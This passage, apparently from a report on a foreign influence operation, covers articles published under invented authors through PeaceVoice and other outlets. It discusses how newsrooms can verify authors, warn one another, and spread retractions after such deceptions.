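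After being deceived, PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. But AI use is a poor test of whether an author is invented, because real authors may also use chatbots and an invented one may not. Requiring PeaceVoice to speak to every new author would address the deception itself and protect every newspaper that relies on PeaceVoice. Dissidents could still use pseudonyms if the editor knew who they were. Small newsrooms would struggle to do even this, and openDemocracy's *Russia tried to discredit Milei in Argentina* argues that the weakness the Company exposed there remains.

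Newsrooms can also warn each other. OpenAI found the No Bell account through a lead from Meta, and OpenAI's short case study gave Code for Africa the name to search for. When Code for Africa contacted Vanguard, the newspaper removed Godsin's articles and one by another invented author, João Fabunmi. The process can be slow. Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August 2026, but OpenAI didn't publish the seven names until October, and new articles by the operation's authors were still appearing that month. OpenAI also didn't name the outlets, so reporters had to find them.

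Fewer institutions in the United States now work against foreign propaganda. DiResta (2026) notes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that the government has dismantled the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which did this work.

Corrections need to spread as widely as the articles did. When Code for Africa published its findings in March 2026, MSN had removed only two of its nine or more Godsin articles. A publisher that syndicates its work could automatically send a retraction to every partner, but nobody can withdraw the YouTube video.
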